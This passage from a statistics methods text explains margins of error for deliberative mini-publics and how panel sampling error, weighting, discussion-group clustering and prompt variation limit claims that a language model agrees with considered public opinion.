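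When the same people answer before and after deliberating, the analyst first calculates each person's change and then treats those changes as the data. If *d* is the average change and *s* the standard deviation of the individual changes, the 95% interval is:

*d* ± 1.96 × *s*/√*n*

For panels of fewer than about 50 people, a slightly larger multiplier is better, such as 2.02 for 40 people.

How precise this is depends on how well people's first answers predict their second ones. If the two rounds have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and a correlation of *r*, then:

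*s*² = *s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2 × *r* × *s*₁ × *s*₂

When both rounds are equally spread out, a correlation of 0.5 between them makes the average change exactly as uncertain as an average from one round. The average change becomes more precise as the correlation rises.

The correlation between participants' first and second answers may be lower than one would expect. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed the 2023 Meta forum and a 2022 one in which people from 32 countries discussed rules for the metaverse. For a typical question in 2023, participants' first answers had a correlation of −0.56 with the later change in their answers, and the variance of the answers fell by 9%. These figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.4 between the first and second answers.

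Suppose 200 people rate a proposal from 0 to 10 twice, with a standard deviation of 3 in each round and a correlation of 0.4 between the two rounds. The individual changes then have a standard deviation of 3.3. If the average rises by 0.7 points, the 95% confidence interval is 0.7 ± 0.46. Two separate random samples of 200 would have given 0.7 ± 0.59, so using the same people narrows the interval only moderately.

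For yes-or-no questions, the margin of error on the change in support depends on how many members switch in each direction. If 40 of 200 members switch to supporting a proposal and 20 switch to opposing it, support rises by 10 points, with a margin of error of 7.5 points. If 20 switch to supporting it and nobody switches the other way, support also rises by 10 points, but the margin of error is only 4.2 points.

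These intervals describe change over the period of the event, whatever caused it. People also change their answers when they just fill in the same questionnaire twice. Goyal and colleagues found that answers in the two forums' control groups became more alike on nearly every question, although these groups had not deliberated or been briefed. To isolate the effect of deliberation on the average answer, an analyst has to subtract the control group's change, which adds that group's sampling error. If 200 controls moved up by 0.1 points in the example, the effect of deliberation would be 0.6 ± 0.64, and it would no longer be clear that there was any.

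### Allowing for weights

So far, every answer has counted equally and been independent of the others. When either condition fails, the interval should usually be wider. The variance grows by a factor called the design effect, and the effective sample size is the number of completers divided by that factor.

For weights, analysts generally use a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = *n* × (sum of the squared weights) / (sum of the weights)²

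If all the weights are equal, the design effect is 1. In the earlier example of a deliberative poll with 160 graduates and 40 non-graduates, each graduate had a weight of 0.625 and each non-graduate 2.5. The weights add up to 200 and their squares to 312.5, so the design effect is 200 × 312.5/200² = 1.56. The 200 people are only as informative as a simple random sample of 128, and the margin of error at 50% support grows from 6.9 to 8.7 points.

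Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers. If graduates and non-graduates disagreed sharply, weighting by education would also remove some sampling error, as stratification does, and the formula would overstate the loss.

### Allowing for discussion groups

People who spend a weekend in the same small group may end up with similar answers, perhaps because they heard the same persuasive speaker. The within-group correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two members of the same group are than two members of different groups. It is the proportion of the total variance in answers that comes from differences between groups. For groups of *m* people, the design effect is:

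1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

The 1 stands for each person's own variation. The second term appears because each person shares some of that variation with the *m* − 1 others in their group, and averaging over the group can't remove the shared part.

Members' answers can become correlated without the members agreeing more. If everyone in one room moves up the scale by a point and everyone in the next room moves down by a point, the disagreement within each room stays the same. But the two rooms now differ, so answers from the same room are correlated.

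In an invented poll, 500 people discuss a proposal in groups of 10. With a within-group correlation of 0.05, the design effect for discussion is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. If weighting adds a design effect of 1.3, the usual approximation is to multiply the two, which gives 1.885. The effective sample size is 500/1.885, or about 265, and the margin at 50% support is 6.0 points instead of 4.4. Other correlations would change the result as follows:

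| Within-group correlation | Effective sample size | Margin at 50% support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 385 | ±5.0 points |
| 0.02 | 326 | ±5.4 points |
| 0.05 | 265 | ±6.0 points |
| 0.10 | 202 | ±6.9 points |
| 0.20 | 137 | ±8.4 points |

An analyst who knows which room each participant sat in can estimate the correlation from the room averages. If the public is evenly split and people answer independently, support in rooms of 10 should vary with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. If the standard deviation is actually 19.0 points, the variance is (19.0/15.8)² = 1.45 times as large as independent answers would produce, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.05. Organisers should therefore publish each participant's room number along with their answers.

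Calculating the margin of error from table averages works badly for a small assembly. Five tables of eight give only five averages, too few for a good estimate of how much such averages vary. The standard correction raises the multiplier in the margin of error from 1.96 to 2.78. Together with a correlation of 0.05 between members of the same table, this widens the margin for a panel of 40 from 15.5 to about 25 points. If members change tables between sessions, as they do in many assemblies, the groups are no longer separate and the calculation doesn't apply.

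### How strongly discussion groups affect answers

The 0.05 in the example is an assumption, and the experimental evidence on group influence is mixed. *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, published by J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, summarises three American experiments from 2004 and 2005. Researchers randomly assigned 3,128 people to 330 groups of 6 to 13 members and tested whether a group's opinions influenced those of its individual members. They found an influence on only four of 34 questions. If they used the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would have produced one or two. Neither group size nor telling members what the others thought made a difference.

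These results suggest that people don't simply drift towards the opinion that was most common in their group at the start. But a group's composition is only one possible source of correlation. A persuasive member or a moderator who asks leading questions can shift the whole group's opinions in a direction that its initial opinions would not predict.

Goyal and colleagues analyzed transcripts from *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 online deliberation with 617 participants from American colleges in 116 small groups. A language model rated 6,232 statements as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). When the average statement in a group was one unit more supportive, the group's average opinion rose by an additional 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Among members who had not spoken about the proposal, the difference was 1.2 points.

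With two invented figures, we can turn this into a rough correlation. If average support in the statements varied between rooms with a standard deviation of 0.4, the rooms' opinions would vary by 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 points. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 3, these differences between rooms would account for 0.64²/3², or about 5%, of their variance. The calculation assumes that the statements caused the shifts, but Goyal and colleagues warn that they may not have, since members already persuaded by the briefing material would also have spoken in favour.

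The rules of discussion may also matter. Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, had 122 students in Geneva discuss political rights for foreigners in 12 groups. In four groups, the moderator asked everyone to take a position at the start and justify it. In another four, members were asked only to introduce themselves, and in the last four they discussed values and facts before taking a position. Group influence was greatest where members had only introduced themselves and smallest where they had taken a position first. Four groups per version is very few, and the students received no briefing material and heard no experts. Still, the experiment is a reason not to apply a correlation from one event to another with different rules.

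### Influences shared by the whole panel

Comparing rooms can't reveal an influence that affects all of them equally. If the briefing material leaves out a strong argument against a proposal, support may be five points too high in every room, and the room averages will vary no more than if the argument had been included.

In Spada and Peixoto's view, a mini-public resembles a single group in a clustered trial, where researchers give a treatment to whole groups, such as schools, and compare their results. Testing a new teaching method on 1,000 pupils in one school would give a precise figure for that school, but it would be hard to tell how much of the result came from the method and how much from the school's teachers. In a mini-public, the treatment is the whole programme of briefings, experts and discussion, and organisers normally run it once.

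Suppose that a country could run the same mini-public many times, with different organisers, experts and briefing material each time, and that these differences gave the verdicts a standard deviation of 5 points in addition to sampling error. That figure is invented. The variance of a single verdict is then the sum of the two variances. With an evenly split public and no other design effects, the margins are:

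| Design | Margin from sampling error only | Margin including shared influences |
|---|---|---|
| One panel of 100 | ±9.8 points | ±13.9 points |
| One panel of 500 | ±4.4 points | ±10.7 points |
| One panel of 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±10.3 points |
| Five independent panels of 100 | ±4.4 points | ±6.2 points |

In this example, a single panel's margin can't fall below 9.8 points, however many members it has. Five separate panels with 500 members in total give a much smaller margin than one panel of 500.

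Spada and Peixoto advise adding groups rather than members unless every mini-public on a topic would reach nearly the same result. In that case, the shared influences are small and a single large panel is enough. They leave open whether a simple format such as a deliberative poll, with a very large and representative sample, might meet this condition. A single event can't settle the question, because one verdict can't show how much verdicts vary.

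Data from a deliberative poll allow a better estimate of its uncertainty than the comparison with one school suggests. Members answer privately, so they can't copy each other's answers, and they deliberate in many small groups that work mostly separately. The spread of answers within and between these groups reflects both who happened to be on the panel and what happened in each room, including dominant speakers, good or bad moderators, and arguments that came up at one table but not at another. The usual confidence interval with a design effect for discussion groups covers both sources of variation.

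A control group can help with a third influence, news that breaks during the event and reaches everyone in the country, though Spada notes that few mini-publics compare their members with people who were not selected. Comparing the panel with controls still can't show whether the briefing was fair or slanted, because the controls don't read the briefing material or hear the experts.

To measure such an influence, organisers have to vary it deliberately. *Expert hearings in mini-publics* describes one way to do this within a single event. At a mini-public in March 2021, during the coronavirus pandemic, five groups totalling 35 people heard legal and social experts on the first day and health experts on the second. Another five groups, also totalling 35 people, heard them in the opposite order. Everyone answered a questionnaire after each day. The first allowed a comparison between people who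 had heard different experts, and the second showed whether the order had a lasting effect.

With 35 people in each half, the margin of error for a difference in support is about 23 points even before allowing for discussion groups, so this design can detect only very large effects. Both halves also had the same organisers and eventually heard the same kinds of experts. A larger poll could split its panel at random and give each half briefings written by a different team, which would measure more of the shared uncertainty.

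Running several mini-publics is not a complete solution either, because averaging their verdicts preserves any slant in a briefing they all share. Spada and Peixoto similarly point out that if every panel lacks a part of the population that knows something crucial, the average verdict will lack that knowledge too. They suggest recruiting one large representative sample and dividing it at random into separate panels.

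### How often a majority would reverse

Many users of a verdict care only about which side won. Suppose that 55% of the public would support a proposal after deliberation. A random panel of 100 will have a majority against it about 13% of the time and will tie about 5% of the time. The table gives the chances for other panels, with the chance of a tie in brackets:

| True support | Panel of 40 | Panel of 100 | Panel of 500 |
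|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 34% (12%) | 31% (7%) | 17% (2%) |
| 55% | 21% (10%) | 13% (5%) | 1% (0.3%) |
| 60% | 7% (6%) | 2% (1%) | almost never |

These figures apply to simple random samples. In the invented poll, where the 500 members have an effective sample size of 265, they would reverse a 55% majority about 5% of the time instead of 1%. If shared influences also shifted the result with a standard deviation of 5 points, they would reverse it close to 20% of the time.

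The figures also assume a known level of public support, so they don't give the probability that a particular verdict is wrong. That probability depends on how closely the public tends to divide on such questions. A panel that votes 55 to 45 on an issue known to divide the public closely is more likely to be on the wrong side than one with the same vote on a question where majorities are usually large.

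### Supermajority rules as a safeguard

One response to small samples is to accept a recommendation only if far more than half of the members support it. Spada and Peixoto found that several practical guides recommend a threshold of about 80%. The guides give reasons unrelated to sample size, such as the need for most members to stand behind the result. But some defenders of mini-publics now argue that an 80% vote would still indicate majority support in the population even if the panel were off by almost 30 points.

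The rule protects very well against sampling error. If the public is evenly split, a random panel of 40 has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of giving a proposal the 32 votes it needs.

But the rule blocks many popular proposals. If 70% of the public supports a measure, a panel of 40 will approve it only 11% of the time, and a panel of 100 less than 2% of the time. Even with 80% support, the panel of 40 will reject it about 40% of the time. A lower threshold is a better compromise for most purposes. If the panel of 40 needed 27 votes, about two thirds, it would approve a measure only 2% of the time when the public is evenly split, and 70% of the time when public support is 70%.

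A rejection under an 80% rule is weak evidence that the public is opposed, because most of the panel may have voted in favor. A researcher who records every failed recommendation as a "no" could mark a language model wrong for agreeing with that majority.

The rule is less effective against self-selection. If the public is evenly split but 70% of the volunteers are in favour, the chance that a panel of 40 reaches 32 votes rises from one in 11,000 to one in nine.

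Spada and Peixoto raise four objections of their own. The first is that pressure to reach near-consensus can stifle criticism and favour the status quo. They also worry that members of minorities will participate less if they think they have little chance of winning, though most of the research they cite for this is about elections. Their third objection is that assemblies will avoid radical proposals, even those that most of the public would like. They admit that case studies offer no evidence of this, but they describe a European mini-public with a supermajority rule whose recommendations fitted existing government plans. That mini-public also had an acceptance rate below 2%, no briefing packs and only two weekends and an online session for deliberation, so the voting rule may not have been the cause.

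The fourth objection is the most important for anyone who treats the verdict as an estimate. Suppose the people missing from a panel would have made an argument that persuaded everyone to prefer option B. Without them, the panel might support option A almost unanimously. The defence of the 80% rule allows for an error of nearly 30 points, but it accounts only for the missing people's votes. If their absence also changes what the other members think, the error has no such limit.

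### The Irish ballots on abortion

In April 2017, the Irish Citizens' Assembly voted on Article 40.3.3 of the constitution, which protected the right to life of the unborn and severely restricted abortion. In the first ballot, 79 of the 91 members who voted opposed keeping the article in full. In the second, 50 members voted to replace or amend it and 39 voted to delete it. In the third, 51 members preferred a new provision explicitly authorising parliament to legislate on abortion, while 38 preferred to deal with the matter in the constitution itself.

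If we treat the voters as a simple random sample, the Wilson intervals are:

| Ballot | Votes | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not keep the article in full | 79 of 91 | 87% | 78% to 92% |
| Replace or amend it rather than delete it | 50 of 89 | 56% | 46% to 66% |
| Authorise parliament to legislate | 51 of 89 | 57% | 47% to 67% |

The first result is a clear majority. Its interval would widen only slightly, to 77–93%, with a design effect of 1.3, which corresponds to tables of seven with a within-table correlation of 0.05. The other two intervals include 50%, so a second random assembly with the same briefings and experts could easily have chosen differently.

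The second vote is still certain as a decision of the assembly. Even if all 99 seats had been filled and the ten people who chose neither option had voted to delete the article, the result would have been 50 to 49. A researcher can therefore check whether a model agrees with the assembly's majority, but the vote doesn't establish which option the Irish public would have preferred after the same deliberation.

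The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because the assembly's members were not a random sample. In the referendum of May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the article and let parliament legislate, well below the lower limit of 78% for the first ballot. This gap might reflect self-selection, but it might also exist because most voters had not gone through the assembly's programme, or because some of the 79 members wanted a much smaller change than the one in the referendum.

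### Why larger panels can make the interval less reliable

When self-selection biases a panel, a 95% interval no longer contains the true share 95% of the time. In the earlier example with a 3% acceptance rate, an evenly split public produced volunteers with about 55.7% support. If the organisers draw panels at random from these volunteers and calculate the usual interval, it will contain the true 50% this often:

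| Panel size | Intervals that contain the true share |
|---|---|
| 40 | 89% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 500 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 5% |

The bias is 5.7 points in every row, and only the width of the interval changes.

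## How panel error limits claims of model agreement

An agreement score is any measure of how close a model's answers are to a panel's. A model that gave exactly the answers the public would reach after deliberation would still usually get an imperfect score. The shortfall depends on the panel's size and the kind of score.

The calculations below start by assuming that the panel is a random sample and that the researcher knows the model's answer exactly, so the only error comes from who happened to be on the panel. Figures without a named source are invented.

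### Matching majorities

The simplest score is the share of questions on which the model sides with the panel's majority. Suppose that 55% of the public would support each of several proposals after deliberating, and that a model supports all of them. The model matches the public's majority on every proposal, but a random panel of 100 would oppose a given proposal about 13% of the time and tie about 5% of the time, so the model would agree with the panel on only about 82% of the proposals.

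| True support | Panel of 40 | Panel of 100 | Panel of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 54% | 62% | 80% |
| 55% | 68% | 82% | 99% |
| 60% | 87% | 97% | almost 100% |

Two panels agree with each other less often than one panel agrees with the population's majority, because both panels contain sampling error. If 55% of the population supports a proposal, two independent panels of 100 will have a majority on the same side only about 69% of the time. A model can therefore agree with a panel more often than a second panel would.

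Panel error also makes models look more alike than they are. A model that named the true majority on 90% of these questions would match about 75% of the panel's verdicts (0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 13). That is seven points below the perfect model's 82%, although the two models differ by ten points in how often they name the true majority.

A researcher can reduce the effect of panel error by scoring only clear verdicts, such as those with at least 60 votes on one side in a panel of 100. When true support is 55%, about 18% of panels reach 60 votes in favour and 0.2% reach 60 against, so 99% of clear verdicts match the true majority. But this rule discards more than four fifths of questions with that level of support, and the score no longer covers issues on which the public is closely divided.

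### Gaps between shares

Scoring a model on whether it matches the panel's majority ignores how close its estimate is to the panel's figure. If 51% of a panel supports a proposal, a model that estimates 49% gets no credit, while one that estimates 95% gets full credit. Measuring the gap between the estimate and the panel's figure avoids this problem, but panel error inflates the gap.

Suppose the public is evenly split on every question and the model puts support at exactly 50% each time. Its average absolute gap from a random panel of 100 will still be about 4.0 points, because such a panel misses the true share by about 0.8 standard errors on average. The gap is 6.3 points for a panel of 40 and 1.8 points for a panel of 500. Asking more questions does not shrink it, because absolute gaps can't cancel. Averaging signed gaps would let the panel's errors cancel, but it would also make a model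 that is 10 points too high on half the questions and 10 points too low on the rest appear perfect.

Squared gaps are easier to correct. On average:

squared gap from the panel = squared gap from the public + squared standard error of the panel

If a model's squared gap from a panel of 100 averages 61 over many questions, its typical distance from the panel is √61, or about 7.8 points. Subtracting the panel's squared standard error, which is 25 for an evenly split public, leaves 36, so the model's typical distance from the public is 6 points. This correction works only if the standard error is right. With a design effect of 1.885, as in the earlier example of a poll with weights and discussion groups, the squared standard error would be about 47 and the typical distance from the public about 3.7 points. A researcher who ignored the design effect would attribute some of the panel's error to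 the model.

### Distances between answer distributions

Two groups can have the same average opinion even if one consists of moderates and the other of two opposed camps. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared models with the results of a 2010 experiment in which Koreans chose instant noodles. On the number of packets bought, no model came closer to the human distribution than a baseline that used the pooled human answers for every experimental condition. Some models did worse than this baseline even though they matched the human averages well.

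A common measure for such comparisons is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares choosing each answer. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If a question has five equally popular answers, a model that matches the public's distribution exactly will have an expected distance of about 0.08 from a panel of 100 people and 0.036 from a panel of 500, because each answer's share in the panel differs slightly from its true value of 20% and all five differences add to the distance.

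The expected distance also depends on the question. For a panel of 100, it rises to 0.13 with 11 equally popular answers, as on a scale from 0 to 10. If 60% of the public chose one of five answers and 10% chose each of the others, it would be 0.07. A model can therefore get a worse score on one topic than on another just because the questions on that topic used a finer scale.

A researcher can use simulation to estimate how far a panel's answers would differ from the model's distribution by chance alone. The researcher draws 100 answers at random from that distribution, calculates their distance from it, and repeats this a few thousand times. If the real panel's distance is 0.09 and 30% of the simulated distances are larger, the panel gives no good reason to think the model's distribution is wrong. This does not prove the distribution is right, because a panel of 100 can't detect small errors.

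How closely a model appears to agree with people also depends on the measure. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) used two measures to compare simulated and human answers to a survey of security experts, and the models consistently looked closer to the humans on one than on the other. A researcher who picks the measure after seeing the results can choose the one that shows more agreement.

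Survey researchers can often avoid most of this error by using more human data. *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a 2026 benchmark of simulated survey answers, used about 100 respondents per question for its simulations but estimated the human distributions from the full surveys. Researchers studying a mini-public have no larger data set to use, because only its members deliberated.

### Correlations across questions

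Researchers who study opinion change often ask whether a model predicts larger shifts on the questions where the panel shifted more. The correlation between predicted and observed shifts measures this. Panel error pulls the correlation towards zero because it adds random variation that no model can predict.

How strongly it does so depends on the panel's reliability, which is the proportion of the variation between questions that reflects true differences:

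reliability = variance of the true shifts / (variance of the true shifts + error variance)

Suppose the true shifts vary across questions with a standard deviation of 5 points, and individual members' changes have a standard deviation of 25. With 100 members, the average shift on a question has an error variance of 25²/100 = 6.25, so the reliability is 5²/(5² + 6.25) = 0.80. With 500 members, the reliability is 0.95.

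The attenuation formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, then gives the correlation that a researcher can expect to observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(panel reliability × model reliability)

If the model's predictions contain no random error, their reliability is 1, and a perfect model's expected correlation is the square root of the panel's reliability:

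| Panel size | Panel reliability | Best attainable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

These limits fall quickly if deliberation moves opinion by similar amounts on every question. If the true shifts had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 5, a panel of 100 would have a reliability of 0.39, and a perfect model's expected correlation with the panel's results would be only 0.62.

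A model's predictions can correlate highly with the true shifts and still have large errors. If every predicted shift were exactly half the true one, the correlation between them would be 1. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) therefore measured the size of differences between societies separately from their pattern, comparing four models with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. On average, the models' estimates of these differences were less than half as large as the measured ones, which a correlation alone would not have revealed.

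### Estimating the best attainable score

In practice nobody knows the variance of the true shifts, but the panel's own data can provide an estimate of its reliability. The split-half method works as follows:

1. Divide the panel at random into two halves, keeping each discussion group together.
2. Calculate the average shift on every question in each half.
3. Correlate the two sets of averages across questions. Call the result *r*.
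4. Estimate the reliability of the full panel as 2*r*/(1 + *r*), the Spearman-Brown formula. It is needed because half a panel is less reliable than a whole one.
5. Take the square root to get the best attainable correlation.

In the example with 100 members, each half has 50 members and an error variance of 12.5, so *r* should be about 25/37.5 = 0.67. The formula then gives 1.33/1.67 = 0.80, and the square root is 0.89. If a model's observed correlation is 0.60, the estimate of its true correlation is 0.60/0.89 = 0.67. With few questions, a single random split can give a misleading result, so averaging over many splits is better.

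Eriksson and colleagues applied this method to both people and models, splitting the respondents in each society into two halves and also splitting each model's repeated answers. The correction raised the models' average correlations only from 0.23–0.33 to 0.26–0.40. Sampling noise was therefore not the main reason for the weak agreement, though a study with a small panel might well have been unable to rule it out.

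Like a comparison of discussion groups, the split-half method can't detect self-selection, a slanted briefing or anything else that affects the whole panel. Both halves show the resulting shifts, so the estimate includes them as if they were true. The best attainable score for predicting the public's considered opinion may therefore be lower than the split-half estimate.

Some researchers use the score of one human sample against another as the upper limit for a model's score. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) set aside a fifth of its 263 respondents, scored them against the rest as if a model had produced their answers, and got about 0.83 on its combined index. It calls this the most a perfect model could realistically achieve at that sample size. But a group of about 53 people has considerable sampling error, and a model that reproduced the population's distribution over many runs would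 not. In the opinion-shift example, two panels of 100 would correlate at 0.80 with each other, while a perfect model would correlate at 0.89 with either.

### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

Suppose 60% of a panel of 40 supports a proposal, and a model estimates support at 46%. The panel's 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 74%, so the difference is not statistically significant. With the same 60% in a panel of 500, the interval would run from 56% to 64% and exclude the model's estimate. If researchers treated every non-significant difference as agreement, they would find agreement more often with smaller panels.

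An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher sets a margin in advance, the largest gap that would still count as agreement, and assumes the true gap is at least that large unless the data show otherwise. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, a model passes if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

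If the margin is 5 points, the observed gap is zero and the panel is about evenly split, the model passes if:

1.645 × √(0.25/*n*) ≤ 0.05

Showing agreement within 5 points requires an effective sample size of at least 271. With a design effect of 1.885, the panel needs about 510 people to complete it. The average deliberative poll in the OECD's database has 226 members, which would be too few even if they were a simple random sample and the model's answer matched theirs exactly.

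Even 271 is too optimistic for planning, because a panel of that size passes the model only if the observed gap is almost exactly zero. A larger panel leaves some room for chance. The next table gives the size needed for an 80% chance of passing:

| True gap | Effective sample size | Completers at a design effect of 1.885 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 857 | about 1,600 |
| 2 points | 1,718 | about 3,200 |
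| 3 points | 3,865 | about 7,300 |
| 4 points | 15,457 | about 29,100 |

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether a compressed model is as accurate as the original, likewise notes that the required sample size grows without limit as the true gap approaches the margin. Its planning formula would give only 619 respondents for a true gap of zero. That formula accounts for failure in only one direction, but a model with no true gap can fail in either, so the model's chance of passing with 619 respondents is 60% rather than 80%.

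A wider margin makes the test much easier to pass. With a margin of 10 points instead of 5, an observed gap of zero passes with only 68 effective respondents. The margin therefore needs a justification independent of the result. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale because this is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the differences it identifies as important are 30 to 48 points, and it repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7.

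Another option is to base the margin on how much humans differ from one another, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) did with people who label data. This would be risky for mini-publics because small panels differ from one another mainly by chance, so weaker evidence would produce a wider margin. It would be better to base the margin on how the comparison will be used. If a city would adopt a charge with 55% support but not with 50%, an error of 5 points is too large, even if panels often differ by that much.

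A pass can still be wrong if the interval leaves out a source of error. In the earlier example, differences between organisers, experts and briefings added variation with a standard deviation of 5 points, on top of sampling error. When the 90% interval from a single panel includes this variation, it extends at least 8.2 points either side, so no single panel of any size could establish agreement within 5 points.

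### Variation in the model's own answers

So far the model's answer has been a fixed number, but most chatbots can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a researcher estimates a model's support for a proposal by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the favourable answers. If the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten runs and 1.6 with 1,000.

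In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates how much repeated runs reduce the variance of a model's average score on a test with right and wrong answers. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. Running each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and running it six times reduces it by five ninths. More runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

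Miller advises against reducing this noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. This advice is even more important for opinions, because a model that answers yes in 60% of runs at its normal setting may answer yes every time at a temperature of zero. A model that exactly matched a panel with 60% support would then appear to be 40 points off.

Prompt wording is a separate source of error, which repeating the same prompt does not reduce. Suppose five reasonable wordings of a question produce support of 52%, 55%, 58%, 61% and 64%. The average is 58% and the standard deviation is 4.7 points. A panel with an effective sample size of 265 has a standard error of 3.1 points at 50% support, which alone gives a 95% margin of 6.0 points. If the researcher had used only one of the wordings, the combined error would be √(4.7² + 3.1²) = 5.6 points and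 the margin about 11 points. Averaging all five reduces the wording error to 4.7/√5 = 2.1 points and the combined margin to about 7.3 points.

The effect of prompt wording varies a lot between tasks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings. In a safety test where other models graded the answers, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, but the choice of grading model accounted for 44%. The grading result is relevant when a model has to classify free-text answers before a researcher can compare them with a panel's. In Messing's safety and ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that allowed for choices such as prompt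 wording and grading model.

### How many people a model's answers are worth

A model's answers can be stable without being accurate. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, repeated runs of the same model produced almost identical distributions of answers, but these differed from the human ones. More runs give a more precise estimate of the model's answers, but those answers can still differ from the public's.

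Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use this problem to measure a model's quality as the number of randomly chosen people who would be as informative. They simulate survey respondents with the model, calculate a confidence interval from the first *k* simulated answers to each question, then widen it by a fixed factor. As *k* grows, the interval narrows around the model's average and eventually excludes the human average on too many questions. The estimate is the largest *k* before that happens, adjusted for the widening.

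Huang and colleagues' method allows for sampling error in the human averages. When a simulated interval misses the true average, this error is about equally likely to move the observed average toward the interval or away from it, so the observed average will also lie outside the interval at least half the time. To keep true misses below 5%, they accept observed misses on only 2.5% of the questions.

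Researchers tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from American surveys, each with at least 400 responses. GPT-4o did best and was equivalent to a random sample of about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, every model was equivalent to about 20 people or fewer. A random sample of 58 has a margin of error of about 13 points at 50% support, so even the best model would have been a poor replacement for a panel of 100.

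The newest model in the test was GPT-5 mini, so later models may do better. Ordinary survey answers may also be easier or harder to predict than considered ones. Repeating the test with mini-publics would require many questions and large panels. Huang and colleagues point out that *n* human answers estimate the true average with an error proportional to 1/√*n*, and no valid interval can be narrower than that. Even a perfect model would get a wide interval with panels of 40.

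### Questions as a second sample

A model that matches 16 of a panel's 20 verdicts scores 80%. If the claim concerns only those 20 questions, the choice of questions adds no error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are published in advance, where a candidate only has to know those answers. But a claim that a model generally agrees with considered public opinion also covers questions the panel never considered.

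For that claim, the 20 questions are a sample, and the Wilson interval for 16 out of 20 runs from 58% to 92%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent.

The interval is wider if questions share topics, because a model that matches the panel on one question about housing will probably match it on others. Suppose the 20 questions cover five topics with four questions each, and the within-topic correlation is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 20 questions give about as much information as 10.5 independent ones, and the interval runs from 50% to 94%. Miller found an even larger adjustment on a reading test with several questions about each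 passage, where the correct standard error was three times as large as the usual one.

For most mini-publics, it is generous to assume that the questions are a random sample. Organisers choose topics that are controversial or that a government has asked about, and a researcher may then drop questions that are hard to put to a model. The interval allows for chance in the choice of questions but not for this selection.

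### Resampling people and questions together

The interval for 16 out of 20 treats the questions as separate pieces of evidence, but the same people voted on all of them. If the panel happens to include too many car owners, its verdicts on road pricing, parking and fuel taxes may all be wrong in the same direction. A bootstrap can allow for this and for the choice of questions at the same time. It estimates how much a score would vary by drawing new samples from the existing data over and over again:

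1. From the panel's discussion groups, draw the same number of groups at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the members of each group together.
2. Draw topics in the same way, and keep all the questions on each topic together.
3. Recalculate any weights, the panel's results and the agreement score from the groups and topics drawn.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. For many scores, the range that contains the middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% interval.

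A small example shows what happens in one round. These are the gaps between a model's predicted change and the average change in three discussion groups, in points:

| | Transport | Taxes | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 2 | −1 |
| Group B | 2 | 5 | −4 |
| Group C | 5 | −1 | 2 |

The average gap is 2.0 points. If the first round draws groups A, A and C and the topics transport, housing and housing, the average is (6 + 6 + 9)/9 = 2.3 points. If the next round draws B, B and C with taxes, taxes and housing, it is (6 + 6 + 0)/9 = 1.3 points. A real analysis would need many more groups and topics, because three of each reveal very little about how much others would vary.

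Resampling must keep related items together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question, so it resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. Eriksson and colleagues had 150 scenarios, but these covered only 15 behaviours, with ten situations each. When they resampled whole behaviours for one of their results, the interval around GPT-5.4's correlation of 0.51 ran from 0.08 to 0.65. The number of separate topics can therefore limit precision even when there are many questions.

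For a claim about the public's view on these particular questions, the researcher should resample only the groups. If the claim extends to other questions, the researcher should resample the topics too. Suppose the groups alone give a standard error of 2 points and the topics alone give 3. Together they give roughly √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 points.

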